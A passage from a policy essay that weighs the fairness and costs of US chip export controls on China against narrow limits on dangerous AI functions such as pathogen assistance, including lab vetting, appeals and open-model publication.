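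The epidemic example is somewhat unfair to the chip rules, because their main purpose is to limit China's military power. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world $10 trillion. If the rules cost China 0.1 percent of its roughly $20 trillion economy, or $20 billion a year, they would break even by making such a war 0.2 percentage points less likely each year.

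The controls might make war less likely by preserving an American advantage that deters an attack. They might also make war more likely, if Chinese leaders came to think their position would only get worse. If the controls raised the yearly risk by the same 0.2 points, they would cost $40 billion a year in all. So the result in this case depends on whether the controls make war more or less likely, which is harder to settle than the size of the effect.

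Some American strategists would not count China's $20 billion as a cost, because they want China's economy to fall behind. That is a coherent aim for a rival, but a government that reasons this way can no longer claim that its access rule is fair to the people it excludes.

### Why narrow limits pass more easily

A limit on a dangerous function does well on most of the five tests. Nearly everyone is safer if strangers cannot get step-by-step help with a pathogen, including people in countries that have no influence over the rule. The same limit can apply to users in the United States, so the privileged accept it too. Most people lose almost nothing that would require compensation, since hospitals can keep their AI medical assistants and banks their fraud detectors. Consent is still missing when one company or government sets the limit alone, although agreement should be easier to reach on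 a function so few people want to use than on compute.

Narrow limits can also become unfair. If American providers vet laboratories in Boston within a week and leave those in Nairobi waiting for a year, they have created another unequal regime. An appeals process and a common standard for approving laboratories would help address both this disparity and mistaken refusals, and would cost far less than compensating whole countries for a shortage of chips.

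The bigger weakness is that a narrow limit on hosted models stops working once an equally capable open model is available. Governments could respond by restricting the publication of a few very dangerous models. Countries that depend on open models would lose some benefit, but much less than they would under a limit on their chips, provided developers could still publish versions without the dangerous capability.
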